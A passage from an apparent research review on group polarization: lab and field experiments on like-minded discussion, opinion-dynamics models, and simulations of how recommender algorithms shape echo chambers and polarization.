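The largest shift, from 0.53 to 0.78, is about the same as moving from 6 to 7 on a scale from zero to eight. The other shifts are smaller, and the shift toward caution in the second set of dilemmas wasn't statistically significant.

In a study of racial attitudes, David Myers and George Bishop (1970) sorted students into more and less prejudiced groups and let them talk without having to agree. The less prejudiced groups moved from 0.33 to 0.38 on the tolerant side. The more prejudiced groups moved further in the other direction, so the gap between the two kinds of group grew. Students who answered twice without discussing the issues in between showed no such change, so answering the same questions again was not enough to make them more extreme.

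By the 1980s, the main dispute was over what causes group polarization. In *Group Polarization* (1986), Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles with 33 independent results that tested either persuasive arguments or social comparison. He concluded that both contribute and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. His effect sizes measure how well each explanation accounts for the shifts in these experiments, not how far a typical group moves.

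### Who moves?

A group's average can become more extreme even if none of its members do. Lamm and colleagues give the example of four people at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5. If discussion moves only the dissenter, from −2 to 0, the group's average rises from 1.5 to 2. But the members' average distance from neutral falls from 2.5 to 2, because the only person who moved became more moderate.

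Lamm and colleagues suspected that such dissenters explained much of the early evidence. The choice of measure can also change the result. Kogan and Wallach (1966) measured how far individual members were from neutral and found no increase after discussion. Willem Doise later reanalysed the same data using group averages and found an increase.

A dissenter who joins the majority is compromising, which averaging models can easily explain if the dissenter gives the others more weight than they give the dissenter. The guarantee in the Partisan Confidence model applies to groups whose members already share a side, so a group without dissenters is a better test of it.

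Myers and Bishop came close to this in 1971. They used only topics on which the average answer, on a scale from −3 to +3, was more than one point from neutral, so most or all members of a typical group were on the same side. Individual members became more extreme. About 76 percent of the arguments in the groups' discussions supported the side that most participants favoured, so members heard many reasons to become more extreme. Lamm and colleagues thought the finding was important enough to need replication.

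### Colorado and Britain

The Colorado experiment mentioned at the start used ordinary citizens instead of students. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) put 63 people from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs into single-city groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Both sides became more extreme on all three issues.

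Members of the same group also became more alike in their opinions. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later article on the experiment by Schkade and colleagues, reports that even anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more uniform, so people weren't just changing what they said in front of the group. Because every group was like-minded, the experiment can't show whether the same people would have moved less in mixed groups. It also can't show whether thinking about the issues alone for half an hour would have had a similar effect.

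A much larger experiment made the first comparison directly. For *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023) recruited 724 Labour and Conservative supporters in England through Facebook. In late 2021, the participants joined a video call and watched a five-minute film about the government's new plan for immigration and asylum. Most then discussed the plan for 30 minutes in groups of six to eight, made up either of one party's supporters or of equal numbers from both. A facilitator opened the discussion and otherwise mostly stayed out of it.

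The researchers assigned people to groups by the alphabetical order of their first names and never told them which party the others supported, but people still worked it out. In the like-minded groups, 77 percent of Conservatives and 94 percent of Labour supporters agreed that most of their group voted the same way, compared with about 20 percent in the mixed groups.

Participants rated three parts of the plan from 0 (very strongly against) to 10 (very strongly in favour), before and after the call. Conservatives started at about 7.8 and Labour supporters at about 2.2. Afterwards, Conservatives from like-minded groups were 0.54 points more favourable than those from mixed groups, after adjusting for their starting ratings. Labour supporters from like-minded groups were 0.65 points less favourable. The gap between the parties was therefore about 1.2 points wider in like-minded groups than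 in mixed ones.

This comparison alone can't show whether the like-minded groups became more extreme or the mixed groups became more moderate. But 66 participants watched the film and answered the questions without discussion, and subtracting the published estimates gives a comparison with them.

| Difference in opinion change | Conservatives | Labour supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups compared with mixed groups | +0.54 | −0.65 |
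| Like-minded groups compared with no discussion | +0.69 | −0.89 |
| Mixed groups compared with no discussion | +0.15 | −0.24 |

The mixed groups barely differed from the people who had no discussion, so nearly all of the effect seems to come from like-minded groups becoming more extreme. This is only suggestive, because just 20 Conservatives and 46 Labour supporters had no discussion. The result also depends somewhat on the question. When people rated the plan as a whole, like-minded Conservatives were only 0.37 points more favourable than those who had no discussion.

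The pattern was different for affective polarization, which Hobolt and colleagues measured by subtracting each person's rating of the other party from their rating of their own, on scales running to 100. The difference rose by 2 points in the like-minded groups and fell by 3.2 in the mixed groups. So more than half of the gap between the two kinds of group came from people disliking the other party less after talking to its supporters, even though their views on immigration hardly moved. On most of the detailed questions about the parties and their supporters, only Labour supporters showed a clear effect. The researchers speculate that people whose party is out of power may be more susceptible.

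The experiment covered one issue and one short conversation between strangers, who answered the final questions immediately afterwards. Participants were also two to three times as likely as the general population to discuss politics regularly with friends. Still, it is the best evidence here that the makeup of a group affects its members' opinions, because the researchers varied only who was in the group.

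Discussion among like-minded people doesn't always make them more extreme. Hobolt and colleagues cite two experiments, by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2015) and by Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021), in which like-minded groups became more moderate. Both used formal deliberation, with norms of respect and openness to other views. Organizers of such events also tend to hand out balanced information, which exposes like-minded groups to outside arguments before discussion starts.

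### Estimates of facts

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, seem to contradict the idea that like-minded groups become more extreme. They asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that the two parties tend to answer differently. Participants saw the estimates of other members of their own party and could then revise their answers. The estimates became more accurate, and the difference between the parties shrank, although nobody had seen estimates from the other party.

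Averaging can explain this if people with poor estimates revise more than people with good ones. Suppose the true figure is 10, and three members of one party guess 8, 12 and 40. Each then moves toward the average of the other two members' guesses. The first two are fairly sure of themselves and move a quarter of the way, while the third moves three quarters of the way. The new estimates are 12.5, 15 and 17.5, so the party's average falls from 20 to 15. If the other party's average starts too low and rises toward 10 in the same way, the parties move closer without any contact between them.

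The experiment differs from the one in Britain in several ways. Participants estimated quantities instead of judging a policy. They saw figures but didn't talk, so they heard no arguments and had nobody to impress. Joshua Becker points out in George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* that participants were also motivated to be accurate, and that a group that wants to stir up controversy might behave differently. These two experiments can't show which difference matters most. To find out, researchers could ask the same like-minded groups for both an estimate and an opinion, such as how many people claimed asylum last year and whether the government should admit fewer.

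The results fit the earlier distinction between estimating a quantity, where people mostly compromise, and choosing a side.

### Do people discount opponents?

People judge evidence more harshly when it contradicts their views. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better conducted and more convincing.

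The famous conclusion that the two sides moved apart is less secure, because the researchers asked students how their attitudes had changed instead of comparing their attitudes before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found that people rated studies they agreed with more highly and often said they had become more extreme, but comparing their attitudes before and after showed little sign of this change. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. On the whole, people on both sides moved a little toward evidence they disagreed with rather than away from it.

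These experiments suggest that the models' discount factor should be between 0 and 1, because a reader can find fault with an opposing study and still be slightly swayed by it. However, the experiments concern written evidence, while the discount in the Partisan Confidence model applies to people.

Research on taking advice comes closer to that. In *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004), Ilan Yaniv asked people for an estimate, showed them someone else's, and let them revise their own. They gave their own estimate more weight than the adviser's. They gave the advice less weight the more they knew about the subject and the further the advice was from their own estimate.

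The model's discount factor is how far someone moves toward opponents divided by how far they move toward allies. Someone who moves 15 percent of the way toward everybody is stubborn but has a discount factor of 1. Someone who moves 30 percent toward allies and 15 percent toward opponents has a discount factor of 0.5. Yaniv's experiments mostly show stubbornness toward everybody, so they aren't direct evidence for the discount. In the model, that stubbornness would make opinions change more slowly but wouldn't change where they end up.

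Discounting opinions by their distance from one's own differs from discounting them by side, as people do in the Partisan Confidence model. A listener at +0.1 is much closer to an opponent at −0.2 than to an ally at +0.9. If people discount by distance, the listener should give the opponent more weight than the ally, but in the model the listener discounts only the opponent. Advice experiments can't settle which rule is right for political opinions, because their questions usually have no opposing sides.

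*Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends* (Guilbeault, Becker and Centola, 2018) shows that people's attention to party can matter more than disagreement. In its experiment, liberals and conservatives estimated a future trend from a NASA graph and then saw one another's estimates. Both sides became much more accurate, and the difference between them disappeared. When the screen showed party logos or other participants' political identity, people learned less from one another. The estimates they saw were still informative, so people seem to discount estimates depending on who gives them, or on whether they are thinking about politics. The formula of Rahmanian and colleagues doesn't include either factor.

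### Do opponents repel?

Experiments have mostly found no repulsion. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) found none even when participants disliked the person they disagreed with.

Older experiments with divided groups support the same conclusion. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports experiments in which 455 undergraduates held discussions in groups made up of two opposing subgroups. The subgroups moved a long way toward each other, whereas discussion should have driven them apart if people mainly wanted to compare well with their own side. The group as a whole also shifted toward an extreme, but this effect was small by comparison. Such subgroups tend to converge least on familiar issues, which may help explain why the mixed groups in Britain hardly changed their minds about immigration.

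A rival group can still affect people who never talk to it. In an experiment by Doise (1969) that Lamm and colleagues describe, students discussed their own school, and some also had to guess what students at a rival school thought of it. The groups that made this guess agreed on more extreme answers than the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance and disappeared when the students later answered alone. Thinking about a rival may have made them show more solidarity in public without changing what they believed.

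None of this proves that repulsion never happens, since laboratory conversations are polite and researchers can't easily make participants hate one another in an hour. But no one has yet found good enough evidence to support a model in which repulsion drives most opinion change.

### Do new arguments from allies push people further?

This assumption has the best support, including Isenberg's review and the lopsided discussions that Myers and Bishop recorded. Mäs and Flache also tested their own model in a discussion experiment with 96 people. Exchanging arguments drove the two camps apart without any sign that people were moving away from opponents. The researchers made sure that allies had different reasons for the same view, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often real friends still have new arguments to offer each other.

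How people process the arguments also matters. In a survey experiment by Banisch and Shamon, about a thousand people in Germany read equal numbers of arguments for and against ways of generating electricity, and they found arguments for their own side more persuasive. The researchers then fitted a model of biased processing to the changes in people's attitudes, and a moderate bias fitted better than none.

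Their result makes isolation less important than it is in Mäs and Flache's original model. With a bias, two people who hear the same balanced set of arguments can form different impressions of it. But the bias was moderate, and people still took in some of the other side's arguments.

### Does a milder ally strengthen a view?

Directional updating requires this, and we can't test it with group averages. Suppose three people with opinions of +0.2, +0.4 and +0.6 talk to one another, and each gives the other two a weight of 0.3.

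| Rule | Mildest | Middle | Most extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | +0.20 | +0.40 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Averaging | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.42 | +0.40 |
| Lite version of the Partisan Confidence model | +0.44 | +0.54 | +0.67 | +0.55 |

In the lite version, the group becomes more extreme and its members more alike, just as in the Colorado groups. But averaging could also produce both changes if the more extreme members had more influence. A person who starts at +0.6 and hears only milder allies would distinguish the two rules, because averaging makes that person more moderate, whoever has more influence, while directional updating makes them more extreme.

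Experimenters would have to follow these members separately. Someone who gives the most extreme answer in a group may have overstated their view a little that day, and will tend to give a milder answer next time even if nobody talks to them. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group of equally extreme people who answer twice without a discussion.

Mock juries provide some indirect evidence. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) had about 500 six-person juries decide on punitive damages. In 27 percent of them, the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favoured beforehand. An award above every starting opinion can't be an average of those opinions. But a jury's award is a joint decision, and members may have heard new arguments for punishing the company, so the result doesn't show that a mild ally was enough to make them more extreme.

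The experiment by Yue and colleagues is still the closest to a direct test, but it was about memory for short film clips. We don't yet know whether a lukewarm supporter of a tax cut makes a keen supporter keener.

Brauer et al. (1995) found that people who repeatedly express their own view come to hold it more extremely. Long conversations between friends who agree could therefore keep making their views more extreme after they run out of new arguments. But in that case people are partly persuading themselves by talking, as in Banisch and Olbrich's approval model, whereas in the Partisan Confidence model people change their opinions only by listening.

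### Has anyone measured the model's numbers?

No published study appears to have measured in people the bubble number, discount factor or starting threshold that Rahmanian and colleagues define. According to the survey *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, researchers rarely check the exact formulas of opinion models against data, even when psychological theories inspired them. The bias that Banisch and Shamon estimated is one of the few exceptions, but it belongs to a different model.

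We can make a rough calculation for the British experiment because the researchers controlled who heard whom. On the scale from −1 to +1, the two parties started at about +0.56 and −0.56. If we treat the half hour of discussion as one time step and give the other members of the group a total weight of 0.6, split equally, the lite version moves like-minded groups outward by 0.7 points on the experiment's scale from 0 to 10. This is close to the 0.7 and 0.9 points in the table above, but only because we chose a convenient weight.

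In a mixed group of eight, each person hears three allies and four opponents, so each party's bubble number is 0.75. With the same weights and no discount, the lite version predicts that both parties move 1.2 points toward the middle. The real groups did not make this shift. For the model to keep both parties where they started, members would have to give opponents only about a fifth of their normal weight.

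That would be a strong discount, but the calculation doesn't show that it exists. In the model of Baumann and colleagues, an ally and an equally convinced opponent cancel each other out even without a discount. Three allies and four opponents then pull a person toward the middle, with a seventh of the strength with which seven allies pull outward. The resulting change is about 0.1 points, too small for the experiment to have detected. The discount we infer from the data therefore depends on how we assume people respond to opponents.

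Experimenters could do better by varying the number of opponents. With twelve like-minded people and one opponent, each of the twelve hears eleven allies, so their bubble number is 11 if everyone has equal influence. With two opponents it is 5.5, and with four it is 2.75. If the opponents were actors who never wavered, researchers could find how many it takes to stop the group from becoming more extreme, then repeat the experiment with groups whose initial views are stronger or weaker. They would also need to bring the same people back several times to distinguish a group that drifts all the way to an extreme from one that shifts a little and stops.

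### Simulated people

Researchers have begun to replace the equations with language models that play people and talk to each other, so that opinions can be simulated as text as well as numbers. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026), 95 simulated people discussed vaccination. 33 percent ended up vaccinated when they could remember past conversations, compared with 53 percent when they had no memory but used more varied styles of conversation. Opinions spread out in every version, partly because the program sets a simulated person's opinion to +1 as soon as they are vaccinated. In the earlier *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), the simulated people tended to converge on the scientific consensus, and split into camps only when instructed to show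 confirmation bias. These results show how prompts, memory and training affect a simulation. They can suggest experiments to try on people, but they aren't evidence that people behave the same way.

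## How can a recommender system strengthen a bubble?

A recommender system can strengthen a bubble by gradually replacing posts or contacts from outside it with ones the user is more likely to accept. In most models, this can separate like-minded groups from everyone else. Whether it also makes the groups more extreme varies between models, because that depends on how people respond to what they see.

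### The feedback loop

A recommender system predicts which items a user will accept, shows more of them, and updates its predictions based on the user's response. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) point out that this feedback loop is especially fast on social media, where users also write the posts that the system recommends to others.

Suppose Ana's feed starts with 50 posts from her group and 50 from outsiders. She clicks on all of her group's posts and 40 percent of the outsiders'. Each day, the system adjusts the mix to match the previous day's clicks.

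| Day | Posts from the group | Posts from outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 71 | 29 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 86 | 14 | 6.25 |
| 4 | 94 | 6 | 15.6 |

Ana's taste never changes, but her feed narrows because each day the system applies that taste to a feed her earlier clicks have already narrowed. If every member of her group has a feed like this, and every post shown has the same influence, the ratio in the last column is the group's bubble number for that day. On day 3 it passes 5.83, the level above which the Partisan Confidence model can guarantee a drift without any discount.

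The recommender can strengthen the bubble only if it learns faster than the outsiders persuade the group. Suppose the group starts at +0.40, the outsiders stay at −1, and a day's posts have a total weight of 0.06. An evenly split feed would move the group all the way to −1. With the learning feed, the group slips to +0.35 in two days and then climbs toward +1. But if the posts had ten times as much weight, the group would cross neutral on the second day, before the feed had narrowed enough to prevent this.

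Recommending contacts changes the same ratio. If Ana hears 25 people in her group and 5 outsiders, all with equal weight, her ratio is 5. If she then accepts two suggested contacts from the group and drops two of the outsiders, it rises to 27/3, or 9. This is harder to undo than a change to her feed, which can show outsiders again the next day, because Ana would have to find the contacts she dropped.

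The bubble number also may not capture a recommender's full effect. Like-minded strangers count as outsiders, so a feed full of them lowers a group's bubble number while pushing its members further in the direction they already lean.

### Red and blue books

Dandekar and colleagues studied three simple algorithms for recommending books. In their model, half the books are red and half are blue, and a user's opinion is the share of red books in their collection. The algorithms use records of who owns which book, but not the books' colours.

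An unbiased user accepts recommendations of red and blue books equally often. A biased user whose collection is 70 percent red accepts 70 percent of the red books the system recommends and 30 percent of the blue ones. An algorithm polarizes this user if more than 70 percent of the books they accept are red.

All three algorithms use random walks, which go from a book to one of its owners and then to one of that owner's books:

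- SimpleSALSA starts from a random book in the user's collection, takes one walk, and recommends the book where it ends.
- SimpleICF also starts from a random book in the collection, but takes a great many walks from that one book and recommends the book they reach most often.
- SimplePPR takes a great many walks, choosing a new starting book from the collection each time, and recommends the book they reach most often.

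The table shows the results of the researchers' formulas for a user whose books are 70 percent red, in a population where half the users own 70 percent red books and half own 30 percent. The first row shows a random recommendation for comparison.

| Algorithm | Red share of recommendations | Red share of books an unbiased user accepts | Red share of books a biased user accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
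| Random book | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| SimpleSALSA | 53% | 53% | 73% |
| SimpleICF | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| SimplePPR | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dandekar and colleagues prove that, in general, SimplePPR polarizes both biased and unbiased users, while the other two algorithms polarize only biased ones. In this example, SimpleSALSA even makes an unbiased user's collection more balanced.

The difference comes from how the algorithms treat small advantages. Red books have mostly red-leaning owners, so a walk from this user's collection is slightly more likely to end at any given red book than at any given blue one. That advantage hardly matters in a single walk, but SimplePPR counts a huge number of walks and recommends only the book where the most walks end, so it always recommends a red book. SimpleICF also recommends only the top book, but 30 percent of the time it starts from a blue book and then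 recommends a blue one.

The first row shows why biased users are much easier to polarize. When half of the recommended books are red, 70 percent of the books a biased user accepts are red. This is the same share as in their collection, so its balance doesn't change. If more than half of the recommendations are red, the collection becomes redder. An unbiased user becomes more polarized only if the recommendations are more one-sided than the user's own collection.

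These proofs assume an enormous catalogue in which all books of one colour are about equally popular. In a real catalogue, a blue bestseller might beat every red book. The proofs also cover only one recommendation at a time, not how users' collections grow. Still, they suggest that always recommending the top-scoring item is riskier than choosing at random in proportion to the scores.

### A platform that reduces disagreement

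In *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, Chitra and Musco (2019) model a platform that changes how much existing contacts see of each other. Each user expresses a mix of their own fixed inner opinion and the opinions their contacts express, following a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

In each round, people's expressed opinions settle, and then the platform adjusts tie strengths to reduce disagreement, measured by the same network disagreement index that Dandekar and colleagues use. The platform can't change anyone's total amount of interaction, and ε limits how far the tie strengths, taken together, can move from their starting values.

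The researchers ran the model on two real networks, one of 556 Reddit users who posted about politics and one of 548 Twitter users who discussed a 2013 election in Delhi. They estimated users' opinions from the sentiment of their posts. When ε was 0.5, polarization rose by a factor of about 700 on the Reddit network and about 60 on the Twitter network.

These figures sound more alarming than they are, partly because polarization here is the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. A 700-fold rise therefore means that the standard deviation grew about 26-fold. The standard deviation can't exceed 1 on a scale from −1 to +1, so it must have started below about 0.04, which means that the Reddit users in the model agreed almost perfectly before the platform intervened.

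In this model, nobody's expressed opinion becomes more extreme than the most extreme inner opinion. Contact between people who disagree pulls their expressed opinions closer together than their inner ones. When the platform weakens their ties, their expressed opinions move back toward their inner ones. This can defeat the platform's purpose of reducing disagreement, which also rose on the Reddit network unless ε was at least 0.7.

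Chitra and Musco call the starting condition "fragile consensus" and explain it with two equally large communities. Inner opinions are +1 in one community and −1 in the other. If each person has k ties to the other community on average, and all ties have a strength of 1, the communities settle at about plus and minus

1 / (2k + 1)

| Ties to the other community, k | Expressed opinions |
|---|---|
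| 10 | ±0.05 |
| 5 | ±0.09 |
| 2 | ±0.20 |
| 1 | ±0.33 |
| 0 | ±1 |

Opinions are near consensus with either 10 ties or 5, so measuring opinions alone would give little warning of what happens when the last few ties disappear.

The number of ties inside each community doesn't appear in the formula, because averaging with people who already agree doesn't change a person's opinion. A feed that adds like-minded posts without removing any from outsiders therefore has no effect on these two communities, but in the Partisan Confidence model it strengthens a bubble.

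The proposed remedy is a small change to what the platform minimizes, from disagreement alone to disagreement plus 0.2 times the sum of the squared tie strengths. Since each person's total interaction is fixed, the added term is smallest when attention is spread evenly, so the platform makes many small changes instead of a few large ones. Polarization then rises by at most 4 percent, however large ε is.

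Disagreement also rises, by at most 5 percent. Chitra and Musco reasonably present this as a small drawback for the platform, but it also means the platform may gain nothing from filtering. The remedy may work mainly by disabling most of the filtering.

### Friends of friends

Many platforms suggest people who share many contacts with the user. This can isolate a group even if the system has no information about anyone's opinion. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and everyone has 25 contacts in their own group and 5 in the other. Strangers in the same group have on average 6.5 contacts in common, compared with 2.5 for strangers in different groups. A system that ranks strangers by shared contacts will therefore mostly suggest people from the user's own group.

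Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization*, simulated this kind of recommendation with users who update directionally, much as in the model of Baumann and colleagues. Recommending people with many shared contacts created tightly knit communities and encouraged polarization, even though nobody was avoiding opposing views. In mixed populations, where contact with the other side moderates some people and repels others, connecting people with few shared contacts made opinions more moderate.

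A recommender's effect also depends on the initial network. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus and colleagues (2021) used a bounded confidence model to test several algorithms, some based on shared contacts and others on similar opinions. The recommenders strengthened echo chambers only if ties between like-minded people already outnumbered other ties. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), the effect vanished or reversed if the network was already divided into communities, perhaps because there was little left to separate. Cinus and colleagues also simulated three policies to counter echo chambers and found that recommending people with different opinions might help.

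Recommendations based on shared contacts divide a network differently from those based on similar opinions. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in one model. At each step, every user gains one recommended contact and drops an existing one at random. Opinions change by nearly the same rule as in the model of Baumann and colleagues.

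Opinions in this model range from −10 to +10. If recommendations are random, everyone ends up on the same side, close to the maximum, so any split must come from the recommender. The researchers varied how much the recommendations depended on each kind of similarity and how strongly they favoured similar people. For opinions, the strength of this preference works much like the homophily exponent of Baumann and colleagues.

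When recommendations depended mainly on opinions, the population split at a strength of about 1, usually into two disconnected camps of similar size. When they depended mainly on shared contacts, the split required a higher strength. One side then became a large majority, and the other broke up into many small, isolated communities.

The proposed remedy is to base recommendations on both opinion similarity and shared contacts. With a strong preference for similar opinions (strength 4), opinions were least extreme when opinion similarity made up between half and three quarters of the recommendation and the preference for shared contacts was weak (strength below 0.4). The two camps then stayed connected and moderated each other. Everyone moved to the same side when opinion similarity had less weight, while more weight made the camps drift apart and become more extreme.

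The spread of opinions would be misleading here, because it is lowest when everyone agrees near one end of the scale. Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore also report extremeness, and the mixed recommender does well by that measure.

*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) simulates people who hold one of two opinions and either copy a contact's opinion or replace the contact. As in the model of Dantas Franco and colleagues, choosing new contacts from friends of friends broke the network into many pieces. But it also produced more polarization than letting people connect with anyone who shared their opinion, the reverse of what Dantas Franco and colleagues found.

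### Separation before polarization

Zhao and colleagues simulated 500 users to find out whether a population separates into groups before or after its opinions diverge. Each user follows about 15 accounts and also sees 10 recommended posts per step. Users move toward the average of the posts whose opinions are within 0.45 of their own. Sometimes they unfollow someone outside that range and follow the author of a recommended post they agree with.

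Whether opinions split into distinct camps before the network separates depends mainly on whether people change their opinions or their contacts faster. If they change their opinions quickly, camps form while the network is still mixed, but if they change contacts quickly, the network separates first. When the two speeds are similar, the network is more likely to separate first if the system recommends posts with similar opinions than if it recommends posts by people with many shared contacts.

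When separation came first, recommending similar opinions made users switch contacts about 32 percent earlier. The final network also contained more closed triangles, in which a user follows two accounts and one of those follows the other. The researchers treat these triangles as the smallest unit of an echo chamber. The number of triangles differed by 123 percent between the two orders of events when the system based recommendations on opinion, compared with 17 percent when it based them on shared contacts.

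When users in the model could repost, many populations that had separated early on stayed split, whereas nearly all such populations eventually reached agreement without reposting. Reposting led users to unfollow more people and left groups stuck at different opinions, even though it might seem likely to connect groups, since a repost can bring a stranger's opinion into a feed through someone the user agrees with.

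Opinion-based recommendation had one benefit. Populations that eventually agreed often became highly polarized first, and recommending similar opinions tended to prevent this polarization. Users saw posts they were willing to consider, so they could approach agreement in small steps.

Zhao and colleagues therefore suggest changing the algorithm as a debate develops. Early on, a platform would recommend varied posts within users' tolerance and make reposts less visible. Later, once the network begins to harden, it would recommend people with many shared contacts. They compared runs that each used one algorithm, so their results don't show that switching partway through would work.

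The later step also conflicts with the findings of Santos and colleagues, since it relies on recommending people by shared contacts, which created isolated communities in their model. Recommending by shared contacts may be better than recommending by opinion but still worse than recommending people from elsewhere in the network.

### The same filter with different users

Mäs and Bischofberger (2015) compared the effects of personalization under different theories of social influence. Starnini and colleagues explain that whether personalization polarizes depends on the combination of the algorithm and the way people change their minds, so there is no general answer.

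Suppose Ana and her friends are all at +0.4, and her friends have a total weight of 0.3. Outsiders are at −0.8 and have a total weight of 0.1. A filter then replaces half or all of the outsiders' posts with more posts from her friends, so the total weight stays the same. The table gives Ana's opinion after one step.

| How Ana responds | No filter | Half of outsiders' posts removed | All removed |
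|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | +0.28 | +0.34 | +0.40 |
| Partisan Confidence, no discount | +0.36 | +0.43 | +0.50 |
| Partisan Confidence, d = 0.4 | +0.43 | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| Repulsion from distant opinions | +0.52 | +0.46 | +0.40 |

If Ana averages the opinions she sees, the filter keeps her from becoming more moderate but can't push her past +0.4. In the Partisan Confidence model without a discount, removing half of the outsiders' posts is enough to reverse her direction. If she already discounts opponents heavily, the filter matters less, because the posts it removes had little influence on her. If distant opinions repel her, the filter makes her less extreme than she would be without it.

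IAST's *Should we burst our filter bubbles?* argues that if exposure to opposing views pushes people's opinions further from those views, strong personalization on real platforms would prevent polarization, and projects that match people with political opponents might backfire. Most experiments have not found this effect, but the article notes that much of the research on social influence took place face to face and may not be a good guide to behaviour online.

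Repulsion doesn't guarantee that a filter helps, either. *Algorithmic Filtering, Out-Group Stereotype, and Polarization on Social Media* (Springsteen, Yeoh and Christenson, 2024) simulates 200 users who move toward similar opinions and away from very different ones. In some runs, users also stereotype the other group, treating each of its members as if they held the average opinion of its most extreme tenth. At each step, a filter chooses which contacts each user sees.

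The table gives users' average final distance from neutral, converted to the scale from −1 to +1 and averaged over the eight combinations of tolerance settings tested. The average distance starts at about 0.50. In the last column, a fifth of users are extremists who never change their minds, and the figures exclude them.

| Contacts the filter shows | No stereotypes | Stereotypes | Stereotypes and extremists |
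|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Own group | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| Most similar opinions | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Most popular | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Least extreme | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

Showing people the opinions most similar to their own is the worst of the five filters when there are no stereotypes, because it prevents the compromise they would otherwise reach. With stereotypes and extremists, it does better than random selection and much better than showing people only their own group, which exposes moderates to the extremists on their own side. Filtering by opinion mostly keeps those moderates and extremists apart.

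A similar reversal occurs in bounded confidence models. In *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019), fragmentation increased when an algorithm made similar people more likely to meet. Starnini and colleagues describe a later version of the model that adds media sources. In that version, the same bias kept the media from making people's opinions more extreme.

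Modelers can also reach different conclusions because they compare recommenders with different alternatives. A recommender can look harmful compared with random contact but helpful compared with the contacts people choose for themselves. The 2024 survey describes simulations in which strongly biased users became more polarized with every recommender, but less so than on a fixed network without one. The recommenders often connected these users with more varied people than they would have met otherwise.

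Keijzer and Mäs argue in *The complex link between filter bubbles and opinion polarization* that both sides of the public debate overlook what happens when large numbers of users influence one another. When they do, a filter's effect on what one person sees does not reliably predict its effect on the population. In the Partisan Confidence model, for example, a group that starts at +0.3 and faces outsiders fixed at −1 ends at −1 if its bubble number is 5, but at +0.74 if a filter raises that number to 9. Raising it from 20 to 40 changes what people see more, but moves the group's final opinion only from +0.89 to +0.95.

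### Do the remedies carry over?

A change that works in one model can fail in another. In the model by Springsteen and colleagues, users compromise with people they find acceptable, and the filter that showed the least extreme contacts worked best. In the Partisan Confidence model, even a mild ally makes people more convinced, so a feed limited to the mildest members of one's own side would slow the drift without stopping it. To stop it, the filter would also have to include mild opponents.

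Another popular remedy is to show users the opinions of randomly chosen people. Starnini and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind that reduced or prevented polarization in simulations. In a related model, occasional random ties weakened echo chambers, but too many made the population more extreme. Similarly, in Baumann and colleagues' model, fully random contact on a controversial issue leads everyone to the same side. Mixing people breaks up the camps, but the reinforcement that made each camp extreme can then make the whole population more extreme.

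In simulations from *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, personalized recommendations slightly increased polarization, even among users who updated their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Giving users a preference for novelty made no significant difference, so changing users' tastes may not be enough to prevent polarization.

Some personalization may still be harmless. Bellina, Castellano and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of collaborative-filtering-based recommendation algorithms on opinion polarization*, studied a system that recommends what similar users liked. When it relied too heavily on similarity, users split into groups that each focused on a single item. When it relied on similarity slightly less, recommendations were still personal but didn't trap anyone. The model also reproduced user behaviour on the music site Last.fm, though people who like the same band have less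 reason than political allies to make one another more extreme.

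## What have experiments on feeds and chatbots found?

Experiments on social media feeds have usually had very little effect on people's opinions, even though they greatly changed what people saw. The main exceptions are two experiments on X (formerly Twitter). Within weeks, one shifted users' feelings about the other party, and the second shifted their opinions on current issues. Brief conversations with agreeable chatbots have also made people's political views more extreme.

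### How common are echo chambers online?

Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2020), in *Echo Chambers on Social Media*, studied about a million users of Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform popular with the American far right. They estimated Facebook users' positions from the posts they liked, and other users' positions from the news sites they linked to. They then compared each user's position with those of the people the user followed, replied to or commented alongside.

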